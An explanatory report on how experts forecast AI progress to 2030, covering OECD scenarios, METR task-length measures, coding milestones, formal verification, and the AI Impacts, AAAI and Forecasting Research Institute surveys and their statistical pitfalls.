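# Expert disagreement about how fast AI will advance, from stagnation to automated software engineers by 2030

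## What the experts forecast and how the forecasts are expressed

Experts' published forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030 vary widely. Some think progress could stop before then, leaving AI systems about as capable as they are now. Others expect systems that can do the whole job of a software engineer, and a few think machines might outperform people at nearly all mental work.

The heads of AI companies have tended to give the earliest dates. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse collected some of them in October 2025 in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was confident that very powerful systems would arrive within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was three to five years away. OpenAI describes AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable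 work. Surveys of AI researchers have produced later dates, including 2047 in one well-known survey. At the skeptical end, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that Anthropic's newest model was very good at coding, but he saw no evidence that it was an important step toward broad superintelligence.

### Four scenarios for 2030

Words like "fast" and "slow" make such views hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, provides a common scale. It uses four scenarios by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the OECD's full reasoning. Each scenario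 describes the best AI systems in 2030 and explains how they came about. The explanations focus on three inputs: computing power ("compute"), training data, and algorithms, meaning the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model.

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do many well-defined tasks that take people hours, but they still state falsehoods with confidence, lose track of what they are doing in long pieces of work, learn little from experience, and depend on people for instructions, context and checking. Adoption may still grow as businesses find new uses for them. Progress could stall because larger models and longer training stop bringing improvements, because developers run short of chips, power or data, or because investors withdraw. No new method as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language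 models, would restart progress. Hobbs and colleagues compare such a stall to passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots.

In the slower-progress scenario, AI systems become useful assistants that complete tasks that take a person hours or days, provided that someone defines the task clearly and reviews the important decisions. Compute and data still grow, but disappointing returns make investors cautious, and energy or data shortages hold developers back. Training in reasoning works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but carries over poorly to other work. Algorithms improve only gradually. The precedent is antibiotic research, in which researchers found many drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s and far fewer once they had used up the easy discoveries.

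Under continued progress, AI advances about as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. AI systems then resemble expert collaborators that can carry out many month-long professional projects on a computer while people set the direction. They also learn on the job to some extent. This requires the inputs to AI development to keep growing at their recent pace. Compute for training the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that growth in compute can last until about 2030, when power supply starts to limit it. A single training run might by then draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all data centers in the United States when the estimate appeared in 2024. Developers would also need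 to supplement their data with video, audio and AI-generated text.

The most dramatic scenario is accelerating progress, in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general. It pursues broad goals over long periods, revises them when circumstances change, and keeps learning after its release. Robots in this scenario still mostly lag behind people. The scenario requires the inputs to AI development to keep growing at least as fast as before, researchers to make major algorithmic breakthroughs, and AI tools to do more and more of the development work. Progress would resemble that in DNA sequencing, where new techniques made costs fall faster and faster between 2000 and 2020.

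Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete by estimating the longest software task AI could complete in each. They measured a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and counted AI as able to complete a task if it succeeds more than half the time. They also scored each scenario on nine OECD ability scales, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every scale.

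| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Scores on the nine scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 2 to 3 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 2 to 4 |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | 4 to 5 |

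The days in the table are full 24-hour days, so the 24 days under continued progress equal 576 hours, or about 14 weeks of office work, compared with a long week under slower progress. The figure for acceleration is less certain than it looks, because Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% rate relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 at a rate of 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

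The OECD scenarios used evidence up to October 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, could complete software tasks of about 12 hours. The estimate came from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, and ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Even the low end exceeds the four hours that the stall scenario allows for 2030. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising and becoming harder to measure. Stagnation remains possible, but as of December 2026 it would mean a plateau at a higher level than the OECD described.

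AI progress could follow one scenario for a time and then another. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. They also describe variants in which some abilities improve much faster than others. In one variant of the stall, AI improves at coding, mathematics and theorem proving but at little else. A forecaster could therefore expect both great changes in programming and stagnation almost everywhere else.

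The OECD interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics and had a wider expert group review the scenarios. The experts mostly expected performance in 2030 to match the scenarios of slower or continued progress, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even over decades.

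### Milestones that are easy to confuse

A prediction that AI will "replace programmers" can refer to several different events, and some of them may come years before others.

The easiest milestone to reach is AI writing most code. AI's share of the code can rise while every engineer keeps working. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that in December 2024 AI wrote 29% of US programmers' code in Python, a widely used programming language, and the share was growing quickly. Even if AI wrote all the code, people might still decide what to build and be responsible for the result.

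Whether an AI can finish day-long tasks is a question of difficulty, usually measured by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can take over jobs. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often need less time. Nearly all the tasks belong to software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, which is rare in ordinary work. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes for 50% success, but Hobbs and colleagues give 26 minutes for 80%. Marcus calls 50% a low bar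 for that reason, and adds that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

Such an engineer does more than write code. Suppose an online shop wants a button that lets customers cancel an order. Writing the code may take an afternoon, but first someone has to find out what happens if the parcel has already left the warehouse or the customer paid partly with a voucher, and the sales and finance departments may want different answers. The engineer has to fit the change into a system that colleagues have built up over ten years, get those colleagues to review it, and watch the first real cancellations. If refunds start going out twice at night, the engineer gets up and fixes the fault. Lee makes the general point that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, that goals shift along the way, and that people may disagree at the end about whether the work was good.

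The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a milestone closer to replacement, the "automated coder," as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone and still employ engineers, because they might remain worth their pay even though the AI is worth more. Full automation of software engineering in the everyday sense goes further, since it would leave none of the work to people.

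Automating AI research would take more than automating coding. A company that had automated its coding would still have to decide which experiments to run with scarce computing time and what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI researchers work toward ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new method has improved a model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had AI models design new tests of AI ability in late 2026, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This result covers only one kind of research task and is little evidence of how long the weakness will last, but it illustrates the difference between skill at coding and skill at choosing what to investigate.

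Surveys of AI researchers use two broader milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. The definitions sound similar, but the combined forecasts in a 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Hastings-Woodhouse gives 2047 as the researchers' date for AGI, although that forecast was for HLMI. HLMI covers every task, whereas OpenAI's description of AGI covers most valuable work, so the same person could forecast different dates for the two.

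Both survey terms concern what machines could do. Diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use, takes more time, and the delay varies greatly by sector. Bengio and colleagues report that developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings have often taken another three to five years to come into wide use in hospitals.

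### Dates as probabilities

Few forecasters have a single year in mind for any of these events. A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all possible dates, including "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The interquartile range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. A narrow range means that the forecaster is confident about the timing.

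Suppose that two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 25% |
| 2030 | 10% | 38% |
| 2031 | 25% | 44% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% | 54% |
| 2045 | 98% | 75% |

Ruth and Omar disagree, but a news story might report that they agree because both have a median of 2032. Omar thinks arrival by 2030 is almost four times as likely as Ruth does. Omar also gives a 25% chance that it comes after 2045 or never, while Ruth gives 2%. Ruth's interquartile range is 2031 to 2034, and Omar's is 2028 to 2045. For a government deciding what to prepare for by 2030, the row for 2030 is much more useful than the shared median.

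Researchers often report a group's forecast as the median, or middle, of its members' answers. Unlike Ruth's range, which shows one person's uncertainty, the spread around the median shows how much the members disagree. Members can give similar answers even when each is very unsure of their own.

Hobbs and colleagues call all four OECD scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities, because they hold that the evidence is too weak. An expert who calls stagnation plausible might therefore mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and readers can't tell which without a numerical forecast.

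### AI researchers and formal methods experts

AI researchers and formal methods experts both have particular reason to think about how much of software engineering a machine can do. AI researchers design, train and test AI models. They study how ability changes with compute, data and training methods, and much of their evidence is statistical, such as the share of tasks that a model completes. Formal methods experts study ways to state exactly what software or hardware must do and to prove mathematically that it does it. Their methods have been used in security-critical systems and cloud services, where an error that occurs once in a billion runs can still matter.

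For example, a very small program takes a whole number *x* and returns its absolute value, which is its size without the minus sign. If *x* is below zero, the program returns minus *x*; otherwise it returns *x*. Its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, could be: for every *x*, the result is zero or more and equals either *x* or minus *x*. The second condition is necessary because a program that always returned zero would meet the first.

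A tester runs the program on −5, 0 and 7, and it correctly returns 5, 0 and 7. Computers commonly store a whole number in 64 binary digits, which allows about 18 billion billion different inputs, so the tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. A million random tests would almost certainly pass.

A proof covers all the inputs by reasoning about cases. If *x* is zero or more, the program returns *x* and meets both conditions. If *x* is negative, the program returns minus *x*, which should be positive. But with 64 binary digits, the usual format reaches one step further below zero than above it, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. On many machines the program then returns that same negative number, which breaks the specification. An experienced tester might think to try this number, but a proof exposes the problem even if nobody thinks of it, because the argument for negative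 numbers fails until someone changes the program or adds the assumption that *x* is never the lowest number.

For real software such arguments run to thousands of steps, and experts check them with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The obstacle has been writing the steps. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a British government funding program built on the view that formal methods were too slow and demanded too much expertise for large systems, while AI is good at the searching that proofs require. The funding program's summary is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because the proof assistant rejects a faulty proof whether a person or an AI wrote it.

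Defense One (2025) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had researchers apply mathematical proof to the flight software of a small drone and then invited expert teams to hack it, but the teams failed. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains that a proof depends on the property someone chose to prove, on the assumptions, and on how well the mathematical model matches the system in use. The Defense One article therefore overstates what a proof can do when it claims that one guarantees the intended behavior under any conditions, even ones that nobody has imagined. For example, the absolute-value program is safe only if its assumption about the lowest number holds wherever someone uses it.

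*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), by a formal methods specialist, argues that AI has changed how much work it takes to produce candidate proofs, but has not by itself changed how much work it takes to trust them. A proof assistant can confirm that the shop's cancellation code meets its specification, but the sales and finance departments still have to decide whether the specification should return the voucher to the customer.

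## Large surveys of AI researchers

The dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the method and results. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, but the answers record what researchers thought in the first year after the launch of ChatGPT.

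### Who answered

Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. Of the people they reached, 15% took part, which is normal for a survey of this size; an analysis of 199 online surveys suggests a rate of around 10% when the mailing list exceeds 20,000.

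A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To limit this, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they paid participants $50 after a pilot showed that payment increased responses. They then used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. This may have made the forecasts slightly too late, because respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

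Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who ignored the invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer, and objected that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Her suspicion has some support, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But citation counts made no significant difference to the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Most of the forecasts were therefore quick estimates by people who knew the technology well but had seldom considered the question.

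### The forecasts and the coding milestones

The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible for AI, with about 250 people answering for each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Six of the tasks involve programming or AI research, and at least four of those were feasible by December 2026.

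| Task | What AI has to do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | Write short, readable code for a job such as sorting a list, given a specification and examples | Reached |
| Payment website | Build a site that takes payments securely, from scratch, given a set of specifications | Reached |
| Fine-tuning | Download an open language model and train it further until it scores better on a chosen test | Reached |
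| Security flaw | Find and repair a flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | Reached |
| Replication | Repeat a published machine learning study to the standard of a recognized reproducibility challenge | Unclear |
| Research paper | Take a one-sentence question, run a study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | Unclear |

The survey included no formal tests, so the last column is a judgment. The four tasks marked as reached have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. AI has improved fastest at software tasks of this kind, and Lee's figure of about 12 hours for a model from February 2026 is long enough for much of the work of building a website. Respondents had given the payment website and the fine-tuning at least a 50% chance by 2028, and AI reached both before then.

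The forecast for the research paper is harder to judge. Respondents in 2023 gave AI less than even odds of producing one within ten years. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a survey of twelve of its coauthors, taken before the experiments, on the chance that an AI agent could write a paper that would earn a favorable review. Seven put the chance at 30% or lower, four at 40% to 60%, and one at 95%. Seven named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and only one named execution. These answers were expectations about the AI of June 2026, not measurements of how the agents performed.

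None of the four completed tasks amounts to replacing a software engineer. In the payment task, someone else has already written the specifications, the part of the work that the online shop's sales and finance departments kept arguing about.

### How thousands of answers became one date

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability that a milestone had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent therefore supplied three points on a curve that rises over time from 0% toward 100%.

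Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw answers to list the median reply to each question. For HLMI, the median replies were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2028, 2043 and 2073.

The next step is to draw a full curve through Hana's three points. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which starts at zero in the present and has a long tail into the future. Its density after *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over time. A computer tries values of *k* and *θ* until the curve comes as close as possible to the three answers. If *F*(*t*) is the curve's probability of arrival within *t* years, the computer looks for the smallest value of

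(*F*(5) − 0.10)² + (*F*(20) − 0.50)² + (*F*(50) − 0.90)².

For Hana, the best values are about *k* = 1.6 and *θ* = 15.5 years. The curve gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at the three points, very close to Hana's answers. It also gives probabilities for years Hana never mentioned, such as 24% by 2033 and 82% by 2063.

In the last step, Grace and colleagues combined the respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities for each calendar year, with equal weight for each person. Suppose the only other respondent is Luis, who answered the version with fixed periods and gave that version's median replies of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. For 2043, the average of Hana's 50% and Luis's 30% is 40%. For 2063, the average of 82% and 50% is 66%. The published forecast date is the point where the combined curve crosses 50%, which in this example falls between 2043 and 2063.

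Averaging respondents' curves can hide how much they disagree. The combined curve would reach 10% by 2027 if every respondent gave a 10% chance, or if one in ten was certain and the rest gave no chance. People who expect a milestone very late, or never, also hold the average down for a long time. Adamczewski calculated that the average curve for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843. For the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves were close to 0% and many others were close to 100%, with fewer in between. The date of 2116 therefore poorly describes what a typical respondent believed.

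Adamczewski also criticized the gamma distribution because it has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always match a respondent's three answers. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points instead, the combined dates hardly changed. The choice between averaging and taking the median mattered much more, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that either was better.

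### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. Because occupations are made up of tasks, a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be very close to it. The combined forecasts should therefore have been about the same, or slightly earlier for FAOL.

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, which produced 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The gap could therefore arise without any respondent contradicting themselves. Still, two groups drawn at random from the same researchers should roughly agree if they understand a question in the same way.

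Grace and colleagues do not know why the groups disagreed so much, but the questions differed in two other respects. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A war or a ban could delay automation, so this instruction should make the HLMI dates earlier, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Among researchers asked about fixed periods, the median estimates were a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL. Disruption alone could reduce 30% to 2% only if researchers thought it more than 90% likely in that time.

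The order of the questions offers a better explanation. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too, so they had a difficult case in mind when they reached FAOL. Many chose work close to their own. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Someone asked about "every task" has no such example to picture, and may think of the many tests that AI keeps passing. The respondents also dated the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, although both jobs consist of tasks. This suggests that the word "occupation" leads people to imagine more obstacles, perhaps the responsibility and loosely defined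 duties that come with a job.

The forecasts also depended on the format of the question. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years. For the same definition, those who were given fixed periods and asked for probabilities reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues also asked people how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level ability in 19 years. That is closer to the HLMI forecast than to the one for full automation of labor (FAOL), but human-level ability is easier to reach in one area of AI than in all human work.

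Researchers evidently did not have a settled date in mind when they answered the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) defends the method but accepts that the predictions are inconsistent and should serve as rough estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to know how much to trust their probabilities.

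Publications that use the survey tend to omit this uncertainty. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited it and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Adamczewski proposed merging the two groups with equal weight and taking the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. That range is more informative than any single date, although part of it reflects differences between the questions rather than differences of opinion.

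### Changes between 2016 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round of the AI Impacts survey, from 2016, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported the second. AI Impacts kept the wording of its questions almost the same, so changes between rounds are easier to interpret than the forecast dates themselves.

| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
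|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences, but the change in sample does not explain the jump, because in 2023 the people who had published at those two gave almost the same date as everyone else.

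Shorter-term forecasts changed far less than the dates for the distant milestones, which shifted by 13 and 48 years. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Respondents apparently had not revised their view of the next decade by much. Little constrains forecasts of distant events, so a modest change in outlook can move them by many years.

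Forecasts have shifted both earlier and later over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey whose respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. But respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had included in 2016. Researchers in 2016 also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive by then, an outcome that would occur nine times out of ten if the 10% estimate was right.

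### The AAAI survey of 2025

Many people cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence for a slowdown. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote about 17 topics, and AAAI asked its wider community for opinions on the same topics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

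The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. It was open to the society's community, whereas AI Impacts drew on a list of authors. Respondents could choose their topics, so a percentage for a single topic may reflect far fewer than 475 opinions. For example, slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning.

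The answers on reasoning help explain the doubts about scaling. Nearly 62% of respondents thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. These methods work with explicit rules and logic, whereas language models learn patterns from very large amounts of text. According to The Decoder's *most ai researchers are skeptical about language models achieving agi*, the panel also named long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past events as weaknesses of current designs. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi said that AI still struggled with fundamental reasoning tasks. She said this before models could complete a long day's software work, but a model can do such work and still be unable to learn from it afterward.

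The question about scaling doesn't include a year. A respondent who expected scaling to work by 2060 but thought AGI impossible by 2030 would have disagreed with the majority. Another respondent could think scaling unlikely to succeed but still expect AGI by 2030 because researchers would find a new method in time. The OECD's scenario of accelerating progress assumes such breakthroughs.

It is also unclear what probability AAAI's respondents meant by "unlikely". One AI Impacts question, about whether AI would be able to explain its decisions, defined "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "very unlikely" as under 10%. If AAAI's respondents used the words in a similar way, many of the 76% may have given scaling a one in four chance of succeeding.

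The question was about AGI. An AI could replace software engineers and still fall short of many definitions of AGI, for example because it is poor at physical work or can't learn a new profession. The 76% doubted that one particular approach would achieve this very demanding goal. They did not predict stagnation, and their answers leave open whether coding will be automated by 2030.

### Newer surveys

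The largest survey since then, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 4,000 AI researchers. It studied their attitudes to AI and whether the most vocal people in public debate represent the field, so it does not replace the dates from 2023. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and reports that the analysis left out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

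AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published forecast dates, so no large survey shows how the wider field of AI researchers changed its forecasts as coding agents improved in 2025 and 2026.

More recent forecasts come from smaller groups of different people. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These participants had chosen to take part in an exercise about AI forecasting, and their definition excluded physical work, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 does not measure how far AI researchers changed their minds. Questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel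 of experts and forecasters, is a better way to track changes of opinion.

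## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track how the same people's forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who will receive a new survey, called a wave, every month for at least three years.

### Who answers, and how

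The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult and recruited from four fields. The computer scientists are highly cited AI researchers or wrote top-rated papers at leading conferences. The industry members helped build leading models or work at well-funded AI companies. The economists include specialists in the effects of new technology, and the policy experts work at research institutions that shape the debate on AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

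According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. So did 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts, and LEAP has no separate group for formal methods.

Few of the people on the institute's lists took part. The response rate was 8.5% among computer scientists (61 of 719) and 3.5% in industry (57 of 1,640). Murphy and colleagues' main conclusions stayed the same when they gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had responded less often. However, weighting can correct only for known characteristics, and the institute doesn't know the opinions of the people who declined.

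LEAP requires more work from its members than the AI Impacts survey did. Each question comes with background data and written rules for judging the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Members forecast quantities, such as AI's share of electricity use, by giving a median and usually an interquartile range. They explain their answers in writing.

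AI Impacts paid every participant the same amount, whereas LEAP ties part of the reward to accuracy through a proper scoring rule. One such rule is the Brier score, a penalty equal to (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 for saying 30%. Saying 10% or 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Forecasters can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, at least on questions that are settled soon enough for the institute to score them.

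### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same three scenarios, which were also used in its related survey.

| Scenario | Software engineering | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
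| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | It does years of research in months or days and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |

An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI can match people on cost and reliability, whether or not companies adopt it. Freelance jobs are easier to hand over to AI than much of an employee's work, because the customer has usually already decided what they want. The rapid scenario still comes close to the automated coder, because AI would also surpass people at most other mental work.

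The next table shows the average answers. The first row comes from LEAP in the summer of 2025. The other rows come from the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutions, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |
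| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Every group considered rapid progress the least likely of the three, despite the early dates given by the heads of AI companies.

The groups' averages are similar, but members within each group disagree widely. A quarter of the AI industry and policy staff gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Economists' answers covered almost exactly the same range. Profession therefore predicts little about how fast someone expects AI to advance.

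### What the 23% means

LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Many readers instead took the first row of the table to mean that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the number that way, as the institute itself did at first.

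The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two questions can have different answers. Take a forecaster, Mei, who sees a 16% chance of rapid progress. Mei expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share that Mei should predict is

0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10% = 22.8%.

Mei's answer would round to 23% even though Mei's probability is 16%. Another member who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of colleagues to misjudge it, would give the same answer.

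Nobody knows how many members reasoned like this. The scenarios fill more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question as asking for a probability. titotal concluded that the results for this question can't be interpreted with confidence. The institute corrected the wording of its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps lead the project, defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a prediction about the panel but not a personal opinion about whether progress was rapid. Karger also said the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not undermine the other questions.

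Karger and colleagues report their own results as probabilities that a scenario will be the best match, so the lower rows of the table are easier to interpret. These probabilities still depend on how each respondent expected experts to judge the state of AI in 2030.

### The dispute over the slow scenario

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios themselves. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress and put its probability at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard noted, for example, that the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, whereas forecasters on the website Metaculus gave mid-2032 as their median date for a reliable household robot. The comparison is loose, because the Metaculus question has more detailed requirements and the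 robots in the slow scenario still need occasional help. More broadly, Bouchard argued that labeling so much progress "slow" could lead people to regard it as the minimum.

One of the LEAP paper's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that members had to choose the closest scenario and did not have to believe every detail. Someone who expected no progress could therefore choose "slow". The author added that the question was never meant to measure extreme possibilities, and that some members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

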